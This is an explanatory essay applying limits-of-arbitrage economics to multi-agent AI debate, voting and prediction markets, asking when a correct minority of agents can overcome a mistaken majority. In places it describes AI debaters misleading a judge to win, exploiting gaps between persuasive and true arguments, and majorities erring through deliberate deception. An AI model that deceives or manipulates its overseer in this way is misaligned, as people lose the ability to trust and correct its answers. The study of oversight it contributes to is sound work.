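# When a truthful minority of AI agents cannot correct a mistaken majority

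## The question, and the market argument behind it

Developers often ask several language models the same question, or ask one model several times, and combine the answers with a fixed rule, usually majority vote. Majority vote works well when errors are independent, but it fails when most of the answers contain the same mistake.

A school problem shows how a mistaken majority can outvote a correct answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) uses it as a sample from GSM8K, a standard test of arithmetic reasoning. One party venue charges a flat $200, plus $5 a guest for food. Another charges $25 a guest with food included. At how many guests do the two cost the same? The correct answer is 10, since both venues then cost $250. If two models overlook the food and divide 200 by 25, they get 8 and outvote a third model that counts the food and gets 10.

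A truthful minority is a set of agents, fewer than half of a group, that hold and report the correct answer. A mistaken majority is a set of more than half that report a wrong one, whether through honest error or deliberate deception. Such splits are common. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) put 1,754 test questions to three models from different companies. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of them. The dissenter was wrong on the other 511, so a rule that always sided with the minority would do far more harm than good. The difficulty is in finding a rule that sides with the minority only when the minority is right.

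Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially more often, up to 97% for one closely related pair, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

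### Four settings

The models in the party-venue case form an ensemble, which means that a rule combines their separate answers. No model reads another's answer. Repeated answers from a single model work the same way. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) took 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics problems from three openly available models. In 43% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was correct. In the rest there was no truthful minority, so no way of counting the votes could have produced the correct answer.

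In group debate, the agents do read one another's answers. Wynn and colleagues follow the common procedure, in which each agent first answers alone and gives its reasoning, then receives the other agents' answers alongside its own and writes a new one. After a set number of rounds (two in their experiments), a majority vote on the final answers decides the result. The model that answered 10 can now point out the cost of the food, but the other two can also talk it out of its answer, leaving no truthful minority by the time of the vote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found this happening in three-agent debates, where discussion improved little on the first vote and raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer.

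A prediction market replaces votes with money. Agents trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast. An agent with a strong reason to disagree can buy more contracts than an agent with a weak one, so headcount no longer determines influence. Shared error is still a danger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. If most traders in a market were models like these, their mistakes would probably push the price in the same direction.

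In judged debate, two or more agents argue for opposing answers, and a judge outside the debate picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may find it hard to judge the work of such a system, and that a second system of similar ability could point out its flaws. With one debater on each side, neither side has more debaters, but the honest debater can still be in the minority if the judge already leans towards the wrong answer or several other models have endorsed it.

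Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies and found that the group itself decides the final answer in 52.3% of the designs and a judge does in 39.1%. Among the designs with an explicit rule for reaching that answer, 46.4% use a plain majority vote.

### Why a few informed traders should be enough

The economists Milton Friedman, in 1953, and Eugene Fama, in 1965, made the classical argument that a mistaken majority should not matter much, at least in a market. Explaining it requires four terms.

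*Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* defines the fundamental value of an asset as what its future payments are worth today, discounted at the risk-free rate of interest. A noise trader trades on error or mood rather than information about that value. An arbitrageur knows the value and bets against a wrong price. Strictly, arbitrage means buying and selling the same thing at two different prices for a riskless gain, but the literature also uses the word for informed bets that carry risk. Settlement is when the truth becomes known and those who were right collect.

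Suppose a contract pays $1 if the answer to the party problem is 10, and noise traders have pushed its price down to 30 cents. An arbitrageur buys 100 contracts for $30 and receives $100 at settlement, gaining $70 from the sellers.

The argument has two parts, and the first concerns the price. If a contract is worth *v* and costs *p*, a buyer gains *v* − *p* on each purchase. Buying is profitable while *p* is below *v*, and it pushes *p* up, so the arbitrageur has a reason to stop only when the two are equal. One arbitrageur is enough however many traders are mistaken, provided that he can buy everything the others want to sell.

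The second part of the argument is that traders whose mistakes are large enough to move prices lose money to arbitrageurs and eventually disappear from the market. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) summarises this argument before disputing it. Friedman, writing about currencies, used the point against people who blamed speculators for unstable prices. He argued that, in general, speculators can destabilise a price only by selling when it is low and buying when it is high, which loses them money.

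An invented example shows how quickly money can move to an informed trader. One informed trader and nine noise traders start with $100 each, and each time a question settles, the nine lose a tenth of their remaining money to the one. After six settlements the informed trader holds about $522 of the $1,000, so more than half of the money backs the correct view even though he is still only one trader in ten. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* (Malkiel, 2003) endorses the investor Benjamin Graham's version of this contrast, that the stock market may be a voting mechanism in the short run but is a weighing mechanism in the long run.

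Malkiel also grants that markets have made egregious mistakes. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) describes one of the clearest, from March 2000. The technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld devices, to the public. It also announced that its own shareholders would receive 1.525 Palm shares for every 3Com share before the end of the year. Palm closed the first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that everything else 3Com owned was worth minus $22 billion, and prices continued to imply a negative value for about two months.

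Anyone could have found that error by multiplication, but to correct it, somebody had to sell borrowed Palm shares and buy 3Com. Gromb and Vayanos list obstacles to such a trade: risk, the cost of borrowing shares, and limits on both borrowed money and the arbitrageur's own capital. A trader who knew the price was wrong might therefore be unable to trade enough to correct it.

Friedman's claim can also fail when every trader is rational. Stein, one of several economists who re-examined it in the 1980s, showed that new speculators can make a price less informative to the traders already in the market, which can make prices less stable.

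### What might correspond to what

The formal results behind these arguments concern markets, and applying them to AI agents is an inference. *TRACE* (2026) makes a similar inference. It takes a theorem that people who start from the same beliefs and honestly share their conclusions must end in agreement, applies it to debating language models, and describes this as a modelling assumption. The table below rests on the same kind of assumption. "Overseer" means the person or system that runs the agents and decides how far to rely on each.

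| In a market | Among AI agents | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The group's answer or forecast | Close in a prediction market; looser in a vote, where the answer flips at one half and does not move by degrees |
| Noise traders | The mistaken majority | Close when the agents share an error |
| Capital | Voting weight, compute or the overseer's attention | Loose: a plain vote fixes every weight at one |
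| Profit | Credit for a correct answer | Loose: a plain vote pays nothing for being right |
| A trade | An argument | Loose: an argument can carry its own proof |
| Settlement | A check against the truth | Close where a check exists |
| Investors who fund arbitrageurs | The overseer who allocates trust | Close if the overseer goes by past results |

Noise traders resemble a mistaken majority more closely than it may seem, because in the model of De Long and colleagues, all noise traders in a given period share the same mistaken belief. Correlated errors produce roughly the same condition among language models.

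The comparison is weakest on capital and profit. In the invented market above, six settlements moved half the money to the one informed trader. In a plain vote, an agent that has been right six times running while nine others were wrong still has one vote in ten on the seventh question. Designers could change this, but few have. Motger and colleagues found weighted voting in only 5.2% of the designs with an explicit rule, and the weights typically came from measures such as an agent's stated confidence or its consistency across rounds, not from a record of correct answers. In 94.7% of designs, the agents' memory covers only the debate in progress, so they have no record of who was right in earlier debates.

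Telling agents that they will be rewarded for correct answers is no substitute for giving them more influence when they are right. Wynn and colleagues told models that they would get one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and asked them to maximise their total. The models abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without the points, and in many cases more often. This is perhaps unsurprising, because earning points gave a model no more influence over the next question.

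The comparison with markets is loose for arguments, and the differences can help or hurt a truthful minority. A trade shows only that someone is willing to risk money, and onlookers have to guess why. The model that answered 10 can write out 200 + 5 × 10 = 25 × 10, and any reader can quickly confirm it, however many others said 8. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) builds on the idea that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. Where this holds, a truthful minority has an advantage that no arbitrageur has, because all it needs to win is a reader who checks. Many questions, including forecasts, allow no such proof at the time they are asked.

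However, a trader loses money on a bad trade, so traders who are persistently wrong have less and less to trade with. A debater loses nothing by making a bad argument and can keep talking. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) treats competitive debate between models as what game theorists call cheap talk, an exchange of free messages in which a debater may mislead to win.

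### The comparison in forum discussion

A forum post on AI safety, *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, compares judged debate to an efficient market and calls the analogy "pretty tight". A seller who charges too much loses customers to a rival, so prices approach the cost of production as sellers become more competent. Similarly, a debater who makes a weak argument gives the opponent an opening, so arguments approach the most persuasive ones available as debaters become more capable.

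The post then considers biased customers. Suppose that people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Competition still brings the price down to the cost of production, but producers make more lollipops than people would want if they knew how much they would enjoy them. Similarly, debaters facing a biased judge will make the arguments that work best on that judge, and capable debaters will exploit any gap between what is persuasive and what is true. The post ends pessimistic about debate, but notes that this view comes from only a few minutes' thought. One commenter agreed that efficiency does not guarantee truth, and compared an efficient debate to a set of probabilities that are consistent with one another but can still be wrong if they start from bad assumptions.

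This is a comparison with a market for goods, in which competing sellers drive the price towards cost. It includes no arbitrageurs, so it leaves open whether a few informed participants can overcome many mistaken ones, and what resources they would need. A second post, *AI safety via market making*, proposed a training method based on the market comparison. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and another looks for statements that would move the human as far as possible from that prediction. The human's final opinion settles the prediction, and that opinion may be mistaken, so the scheme still has the weakness that the lollipop example showed.

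### Resources, horizon and coordination

Friedman and Fama's argument makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: arbitrageurs can bet enough, they can wait long enough, and they can act together when none of them is large enough alone.

An arbitrageur with $30 cannot absorb $3,000 of mistaken selling. In Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's model, arbitrageurs can also lose capital when it is most needed, because investors withdraw money from those whose bets have so far lost. An overseer who gives less weight to an agent because it keeps disagreeing with the majority would be doing something similar.

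The horizon matters because a wrong price can become more wrong before it is corrected. De Long and colleagues point out that an arbitrageur who buys at 30 cents and has to sell at 20 loses money even though the judgement was correct. An AI agent is in a comparable position if its forecast proves right a year after the overseer has stopped listening to it.

Informed traders can struggle to coordinate even when they have plenty of money between them. If none can move the price alone, each does best to wait until the others are about to act, but none can be sure when that will be. Economists call this synchronization risk. A vote has no such timing risk, but truthful agents in a group debate can fail in a related way. Each may see mostly wrong answers and give up its own before learning that others shared it.

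## Theory: when the informed run out of resources

In a textbook arbitrage the trader needs no money, because selling the more expensive asset pays for buying the cheaper one. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, begin with a trade in German government bond futures that is close to the textbook case but still needs cash. In their example, the same contract costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt has to deposit DM6,500 with the two exchanges as security. If the prices then meet at DM242,500, he collects DM5,000 and gets his deposit back. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the exchange there charges him DM5,000 immediately, and he has to find the money or close the trade at a loss.

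An arbitrageur with enough money of his own would cover his losses and wait. But most professional arbitrageurs invest other people's money, and those investors may see only the losses. Shleifer and Vishny's model shows how the investors' reaction affects the price.

### The model

The model has one asset, three periods and three groups of people. Arbitrageurs know the asset's value, *V*. Noise traders undervalue it. Investors supply the arbitrageurs' money but do not trade the asset or know its value. In period 3 the value becomes known and the price equals *V*, so anyone who buys below *V* and holds on is certain to profit. Any failure to correct the price must therefore come from what happens before period 3.

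In period 1 the noise traders together spend *V* − S₁ on the asset, where S₁ measures their pessimism in money. In period 2, with probability 1 − *q*, they recognise their mistake and the price returns to *V*. With probability *q*, their pessimism grows to S₂. De Long and colleagues call this possibility noise trader risk.

There is one unit of the asset, so its price is simply the total that people spend on it:

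p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

Here D₁ is what the arbitrageurs invest in period 1 out of their starting funds, F₁. F₂ is what they have left in period 2 if the noise traders' pessimism deepens. They then invest all of it, because the next price is certain to be *V*. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the arbitrageurs' funds are smaller than the noise traders' error in both periods, so they can narrow the gap between the price and *V* but not close it.

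The remaining equation is the funding rule:

F₂ = F₁ + a × D₁ × (p₂/p₁ − 1)

The term in brackets is the return on the asset between the two periods, and *a* measures how strongly investors respond to it. If *a* is 1, the arbitrageurs lose what the trade lost and nobody replaces it. If *a* is 1.2, investors withdraw a further 20 cents for every dollar lost. If *a* is 0, investors replace any loss in full. Shleifer and Vishny call this arrangement performance-based arbitrage. It is an example of performance-based funding, which means giving or withdrawing resources according to past results rather than how good the present opportunity is.

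### A worked example

Shleifer and Vishny set V = 1, F₁ = 0.2, a = 1.2, S₁ = 0.3 and S₂ = 0.4. The price in period 1 would be 0.70 without arbitrageurs, and 0.90 if arbitrageurs invest everything they have.

Now suppose that the pessimism deepens. A lower price shrinks the arbitrageurs' funds, which in turn lowers the price. Solving the two equations together gives a price of 0.7636 and funds of 0.1636. The funds have fallen by 0.0364, of which about 0.0303 is the drop in the value of the arbitrageurs' holding and 0.0061 is money that investors withdrew.

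The arbitrageurs have to sell to pay those investors, so their share of the asset falls from 22.2% in period 1 to 21.4% in period 2. They sell even though the return from buying and holding to period 3 has almost tripled, from 11% at the period 1 price of 0.90 to 31% at the period 2 price of 0.7636.

The same equations show that much depends on how the investors respond. The table covers the case where the arbitrageurs invested everything in period 1 and the pessimism then deepened.

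| Investors' response (*a*) | Arbitrageurs' funds, period 2 | Price, period 2 | Share of the asset they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (losses made good) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 25.0% |
| 1 (no new money, no withdrawals) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 22.2% |
| 1.2 (Shleifer and Vishny's example) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 21.4% |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.720 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0% |

With a = 1.2, the price is 24 cents too low. It would still be 20 cents too low if the investors had replaced every loss, because 0.2 is not enough money to offset an error of 0.4. Most of the mispricing in the example therefore comes from the arbitrageurs' limited funds, and the funding rule adds only 4 cents.

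### Holding money back

Arbitrageurs who foresee this might keep some cash for period 2. The better choice depends on *q*, the probability that the pessimism deepens. An extra dollar invested at 0.90 gains 11.1 cents if the price recovers. If the price falls to 0.7636 instead, that dollar loses 15.2 cents. The arbitrageur could have invested those 15.2 cents at the lower price and earned 31%, so the full cost is 19.8 cents. The expected gain equals the expected cost when *q* is about 0.36. Shleifer and Vishny call this threshold *q\** and report it as 0.35, while Arnold (2006), in *Anything is Possible*, recalculates it as 0.359.

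The arbitrageurs invest everything when *q* is below the threshold and keep some cash in reserve when it is above. The reserve makes the price less accurate in period 1 but more accurate in period 2. At *q* = 0.5 they invest 0.1743, so the price in period 1 is only 0.8743. If the pessimism deepens, they have 0.1766 to spend in period 2 and the price falls to 0.7766. They also buy more of the asset in that period instead of selling it. When *q* is between the threshold and about 0.39, the reserve is too small to prevent them from having to sell.

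The fear of losing funds can therefore weaken arbitrage before anyone withdraws any money. Gromb and Vayanos add that this caution may not go far enough. Each arbitrageur considers what a forced sale would cost him, but ignores that his sale lowers the price at which the others have to sell. In a related model with limits on borrowing, everyone can be better off if arbitrageurs start with smaller positions.

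### Extreme circumstances

Arbitrageurs are most likely to invest everything when the price is already far too low and will probably recover. Shleifer and Vishny call these conditions "extreme circumstances", and two of their propositions describe what happens if the price then falls further.

Proposition 3 covers the case where arbitrageurs have invested everything in period 1 and the pessimism then deepens. If *a* is greater than 1, they will have less money in the asset and also own less of it. The second result is stronger, because the value of a holding falls with the price even if nobody sells, but its size falls only if the arbitrageurs are selling. If *a* = 1, they own the same amount of the asset as before.

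Under Proposition 4, when *a* is above 0, each additional cent of pessimism in period 2 lowers the price by more than one cent, and the effect grows with *a*. If investors replaced all losses (*a* = 0), the price would fall by exactly one cent. In the example it falls by 1.36 cents, and with *a* = 2 it would fall by 1.8 cents. The arbitrageurs still keep the price higher than it would be without them, but their support shrinks as the error grows.

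If *a* is high enough, the arbitrageurs leave the market. Shleifer and Vishny say this happens when *a* × F₁ exceeds p₁, which in the example means *a* above 4.5. Arnold's analysis implies a lower threshold, *a* = 3. Without arbitrageurs, the price would be 0.60, a third less than 0.90. At *a* = 3, investors' withdrawals triple every loss, so a fall of one third wipes out the arbitrageurs' funds, and the price falls to 0.60 because they have left.

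Arnold also found that once *a* is above Shleifer and Vishny's limit, the same conditions can be consistent with several different prices. In the version published in 2009, Arnold adds that even within their limit, the only equilibrium may be one where it is worthwhile to invest everything or nothing, but not an amount in between. This is because an arbitrageur who will lose all his funds in the bad case anyway has nothing more to lose by betting the rest. These complications affect how far the example generalises, but they don't change its numbers.

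Shleifer and Vishny claim only that stronger performance-based funding makes markets less efficient in extreme circumstances. In their model, the price in period 2 either recovers completely or falls further. If it could recover partway, the arbitrageurs' early gains would attract more money, which would speed up the rest of the correction. They therefore conclude that no general statement about *a* and market efficiency is possible.

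They give the example of American commercial banks, whose shares fell sharply in 1990 and 1991. Many investors who specialised in underpriced stocks bought heavily. The shares kept falling, these investors lost most of the money they managed, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. Bank shares later earned very high returns, but many of the investors' funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

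### Why the investors withdraw

In the model, investors are fully rational even when they take money away from an arbitrageur just as his trade has become more profitable. They do not know how he trades, partly because he keeps his strategy secret to stop others copying it, and they could not easily judge an explanation if he gave one. They can see his returns, but a loss may come from chance, a worsening of the noise traders' mistake, or a lack of skill.

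Suppose that 80 of 100 arbitrageurs are skilled. Skilled arbitrageurs lose money in 35% of periods, when the mistake they are betting against gets worse, and unskilled ones lose money in 70%. In a typical period, 28 skilled and 14 unskilled arbitrageurs will report a loss. An investor who knows only that an arbitrageur lost money should therefore lower the probability that the arbitrageur is skilled from 80% to 67%. Moving some money elsewhere is sensible, even though two thirds of the arbitrageurs who lose funding are skilled.

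Investors should respond more strongly to losses when skill varies widely between arbitrageurs, and less strongly when noise traders' moods are the main cause of the losses. If everyone knew that all arbitrageurs were equally skilled, a loss caused by deepening pessimism would be a reason to give them more money. Shleifer and Vishny also expect investors to be more patient with established funds than with new ones, because a single bad period is less informative about a fund with a long record. Established funds should then earn more in the long run, since they still have money when prices are furthest from value.

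Shleifer and Vishny doubt that an arbitrageur could prove his skill by offering to cover part of his investors' future losses. After a bad period he may lack the money to make such a promise, and he may be unsure of his own ability. Contracts that pay only for success do not necessarily keep out unskilled imitators either, because imitators have less to gain from other work and some of them will succeed by luck.

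### Objections to the model

Shleifer and Vishny argue that others react faster than investors, who may take long enough for a moderate error to correct itself. Lenders usually demand repayment as soon as the assets securing a loan fall close to the value of the debt, and a manager who is unsure about a trader may order him to close a losing position. Arbitrageurs may also sell early because they fear withdrawals later. The financial crisis provides some evidence of this. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, cut their stock holdings by 31% in the sell-off of late 2008. Francesco Franzoni reports in his 2026 lecture notes on the limits of arbitrage that later withdrawals explain 43% of the hedge fund sell-offs of 2007 and 2008. Investors had to give notice, so the funds could sell before the money left.

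Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs also get little protection from diversification, which works because a fund with many unrelated trades will rarely lose on all of them at once. They specialize in the few markets they know well enough to spot errors in, so they are exposed when one of those markets moves against them.

A harder objection is that other arbitrageurs, whose funding does not depend on past results, could buy at 0.7636, and enough of them would reverse the fall and end the forced selling. Shleifer and Vishny accept this, but answer that after a very large shock most people who understand the market will already have invested, and that outsiders lack the experience and reputation to trade there with other people's money.

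This answer assumes that the people with money cannot understand the trade. Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, drop that assumption and still find that arbitrageurs run short of capital. In their model, a bank has unlimited capital and can follow the arbitrageur's reasoning, so it could also carry out the trade without him. The bank usually doesn't steal ideas, because arbitrageurs would stop bringing it new ones if it did. But stealing an exceptionally profitable idea is worth more to the bank than the future business it would lose. Arbitrageurs therefore keep their best ideas to themselves and trade on them with too little money.

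Investors could also agree in advance not to withdraw. Some hedge funds lock money in for a fixed period, and investors in a closed-end fund cannot withdraw at all. Shleifer and Vishny reply that such terms are uncommon because they leave investors stuck with a bad manager. In 1993 closed-end funds held $20.1 billion of American shares, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds.

Stein (2005), in *Why Are Most Funds Open-End?*, shows how lock-ups can be rare even when forced selling costs investors a lot. A skilled manager can attract money by letting investors leave whenever they like, because an unskilled manager has more to fear from making that promise. Unskilled managers then have to make the same promise or lose their investors. Once every fund offers it, investors can no longer use it to identify skilled managers, and all managers avoid trades that might lose money before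 they pay off. Both investors and managers may end up worse off than if every fund had locked its money in.

Lock-ups seem to help. According to *Open-end organizational structures and limits to arbitrage*, closed-end funds buy more underpriced stocks than open-end funds do, and hedge funds with strong limits on withdrawal trade more against long-term mispricing than other hedge funds. But lock-ups seem to help only partly. In a calibrated model in *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup*, the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, even with lock-ups.

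### Why Friedman could still be right on average

The model is consistent with Friedman's claim that destabilising speculators lose money, because on average its arbitrageurs make money and move prices towards value. In the example, they make money even when the pessimism deepens. The 0.214 units they hold in period 2 are worth 0.214 in period 3, more than the 0.2 they started with.

Arbitrageurs lose money in period 2, when the price is furthest from value. An average over all periods hides this because it combines the many times when they had enough money with the few when they did not. Friedman's argument also depends on money moving to those who are right, but in this model money moves away from them before it eventually moves to them.

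### An overseer who rewards agreement

By inference, the closest counterpart to Shleifer and Vishny's investors among AI agents is an overseer who cannot check the answers and weights each agent by how much the group has recently agreed with it. This can be as reasonable as judging an arbitrageur by his returns. In the three-model test by He and colleagues, for example, the lone dissenter was wrong about three times out of four.

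Suppose ten agents discuss a question. Four are right and six are wrong, and the overseer sets each agent's weight to the share of the group that gave the same answer. The four get 0.4 each and the six get 0.6 each, so the truthful minority makes up 40% of the group but has 31% of the weight. If the majority then persuades two of the four to switch, the remaining two get 0.2 each and the other eight get 0.8 each, so the truthful minority is now 20% of the group and has 6% of the weight. The overseer has reduced the dissenters' influence as more of the group became wrong, without learning anything new about the question.

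In both cases, the mistaken side influences the measure used to judge the informed side. In period 2, the investors judge the arbitrageurs by a price that the noise traders helped set, and the overseer judges the dissenters by the opinions of the agents they disagree with.

Some existing designs contain part of this rule. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) updates each agent's trust weight after every round of discussion. It combines the old weight with a score based partly on agreement with the majority and partly on a verifier's assessment of the agent's reasoning. Suppose the verifier's share of the score is *ρ*, and it gives a correct dissenter 1 and the majority 0, while agreement gives the dissenter 0 and the majority 1. The dissenter then scores *ρ* and each member of the majority 1 − *ρ*, so the dissenter gains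 trust relative to the others only if *ρ* is above one half. For mathematics or code, the verifier can be an external test. Where no such test exists, Gou and Liu use another language model, which might share the majority's mistake. Their system does favour dissenters when it chooses whose messages an agent will read, by giving extra credit to senders who disagree with that agent.

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a harsher design that can deactivate agents, round by round, if they do not align with the group's emerging consensus. This resembles arbitrageurs leaving the market, except that a dissenter can lose all its influence without having made a mistake.

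The parallel would no longer hold if weights depended on verified results. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) recommends basing any extra weight on evidence such as an agent's past reliability on the same kind of task, and checking the answer when agents disagree. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab built a system of this kind for agents that write contradictory claims into a shared memory. An agent's trust score "changes only through externally adjudicated outcomes", so disagreeing with the others does not lower it. The system keeps a separate score for each subject and ignores the agent's stated confidence. On a synthetic benchmark, it settled 58% of the conflicts and got 69% of those right. With every trust score fixed at a neutral value, it settled 33% and got 63% of those right.

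But verified results take time to accumulate. For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues use a cautious estimate of an agent's accuracy, which is only 0.61 for an agent that has been right six times out of six. Scores also move halfway back to the neutral value of 0.5 every 30 days. An agent with a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.75 after a month without a verified answer and to about 0.56 after three, even if everything it said during that time was true.

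## Theory: when the truth is settled too late

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, an arbitrageur who can hold a position until period 3 is certain to profit. The earlier model of De Long and colleagues has no such final period. Each trader lives for two periods, buying assets when young and selling them to the next generation when old. Although no investors withdraw money from these traders and they can sell short without limit, the price stays wrong because an informed trader has to sell at a price that depends on the next generation's mistakes.

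### Why informed traders hold back

The model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, *r*, every period forever. Anyone can exchange a unit of the safe asset for $1 of goods and back again, so its price is always $1. The supply of the other asset is fixed at one unit per trader. It pays the same dividends, so it is also worth $1, but its price depends on demand.

A share *n* of the traders are noise traders. They misjudge the next price by an amount eₜ, which is positive when they are too optimistic. The error varies unpredictably from one generation to the next, with mean *m* and variance σ². The other traders are arbitrageurs, who know everything except how wrong the next generation will be. Each arbitrageur buys this many units:

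(r + expected next price − (1 + r) × price) ÷ (2γ × variance of next price)

The top of this fraction is the expected gain from holding a unit instead of the same money in the safe asset, and γ measures how strongly the trader dislikes risk. If he knew the next price, the variance would be zero and he would trade without limit against any error. Noise traders use the same formula but add eₜ to the expected gain. Demand then equals supply at the price

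pₜ = 1 + n(eₜ − m)/(1 + r) + nm/r − 2γn²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

The table explains each term and gives its average value in an invented example, where *r* is 5%, half the traders are noise traders, *m* and σ are both 0.02, and γ is 138.

| Term | Meaning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The asset's true value | $1.00 |
| n(eₜ − m)/(1 + r) | How much more optimistic than usual today's noise traders are | $0.00 |
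| nm/r | The noise traders' usual optimism, now and in every later period | +$0.20 |
| −2γn²σ²/(r(1 + r)²) | The discount for not knowing what later noise traders will believe | −$0.50 |

The noise traders in this example are usually optimists, yet the asset sells for an average of 70 cents. Its dividends carry no risk, so the whole discount comes from uncertainty about other people's opinions. A discount this large requires extremely cautious traders, since the price typically strays only about one cent from its average, but the direction of the effect is general. The variance of the next price grows with the square of *n*, so arbitrageurs facing twice as many noise traders buy only a quarter as much for the same expected gain.

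An arbitrageur who lived for ever could ignore all this. He could sell a unit of the safe asset short for $1, buy a unit of the other asset for 70 cents and keep the 30-cent difference. The dividends he received would always cover the dividends he owed, and he would never have to sell. Traders with long but finite lives also bet more than those who live for two periods, because they collect more dividends and have more chances to sell at a good price.

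A known final date would have a similar effect. If everyone knew that the asset would pay a fixed sum next period, arbitrageurs would want to trade unlimited amounts at any price that didn't reflect that payment. De Long and colleagues add that mispricing can survive even with a known final date if dividends are risky.

Real mispricings can take years to end. Franzoni (2026), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, summarises a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 82 cases like 3Com and Palm. The time to convergence averaged 236 days but ranged from 1 to 2,796. In about 30% of the cases the prices never converged, because of events such as bankruptcy or a takeover.

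An overseer could give AI agents the same short horizon by scoring each forecast against the group's next forecast instead of the outcome. If an agent says 70% and the group moves from 50% to 45% the next month, the agent scores badly even if 70% was right. It would do better to predict the group's next forecast. This is an inference from the model, but the agent would have the same incentive as a trader who must sell before settlement.

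### How noise traders can earn more

In the example, an arbitrageur holds 0.6 units on average and a noise trader 1.4. Each unit earns 1.5 cents a period more than the same money in the safe asset, so the noise trader's extra 0.8 units earn 1.2 cents. He loses 0.8 cents of this by buying most when other noise traders have pushed the price up. He still earns 0.4 cents a period more than the arbitrageur, because his optimism makes him hold more of an asset that noise traders like him make cheap.

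This requires noise traders to be moderately optimistic on average. Pessimistic ones hold too little to benefit, and very optimistic ones push the price so high that the extra return disappears. The higher earnings also come with enough extra risk to leave them worse off than arbitrageurs, if one measures welfare using the true probabilities.

De Long and colleagues warn that high expected wealth does not guarantee survival. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 with probability 0.7. Someone who bets everything on ten such contracts in a row has expected wealth of 29 times the starting amount, but a 97% chance of ending with nothing. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) makes this a central criticism. De Long and colleagues' model fixes the number of noise traders in advance, so it cannot show whether they would lose their influence over time.

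De Long and colleagues also let the share of noise traders change, with a few new investors in each generation copying whichever strategy recently earned more. If dividends are risky, noise traders never die out. If newcomers instead compare how well off each strategy left its users, allowing for risk, the noise traders' share shrinks towards zero. An overseer who chooses agents by raw recent scores might similarly keep promoting lucky risk-takers.

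### When every bet settles

Economists call Friedman's opposing view, that money moves to accurate traders, the market selection hypothesis. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) derive a simple version from a prediction market in which each bet settles before the next begins. The bettors follow John Kelly's 1956 rule of maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets without risking ruin.

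Suppose that a contract costs *p* and pays $1 if an event happens. A bettor who believes that the event has probability *b*, higher than *p*, stakes a share (b − p)/(1 − p) of his wealth. Each dollar staked buys 1/p contracts. His wealth is therefore multiplied by

b/p if the event happens, or (1 − b)/(1 − p) if it does not.

The same two formulas hold for a bettor whose *b* is below *p* and who bets against the event.

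The bettors trade only with one another, so their total wealth stays the same. Call the total 1 and bettor *i*'s share of it wᵢ. If the event happens, the new shares are wᵢbᵢ/p, and they must still add up to 1. It follows that

p = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. If wᵢ was the probability, before the event, that bettor *i* had the right forecast, Bayes' rule also gives the new share wᵢbᵢ/p. So each outcome updates the price even if no bettor changes his mind. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors with fixed random beliefs bet 15 times on an event that happened 10 times. Bettors whose beliefs were near two thirds ended up with most of the money.

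Suppose the true probability is 0.7, the majority believes 0.5, and the informed bettors hold 1% of the money. The price starts at 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.502. The informed bettors stake about 40% of their wealth. If the event happens, their share of the money rises to 1.39%, and if it does not, it falls to 0.60%.

The ratio of informed to uninformed wealth shows the speed of the process, because *p* cancels out of it. The ratio is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 when the event happens and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when it does not. The expected change in its logarithm is

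0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082

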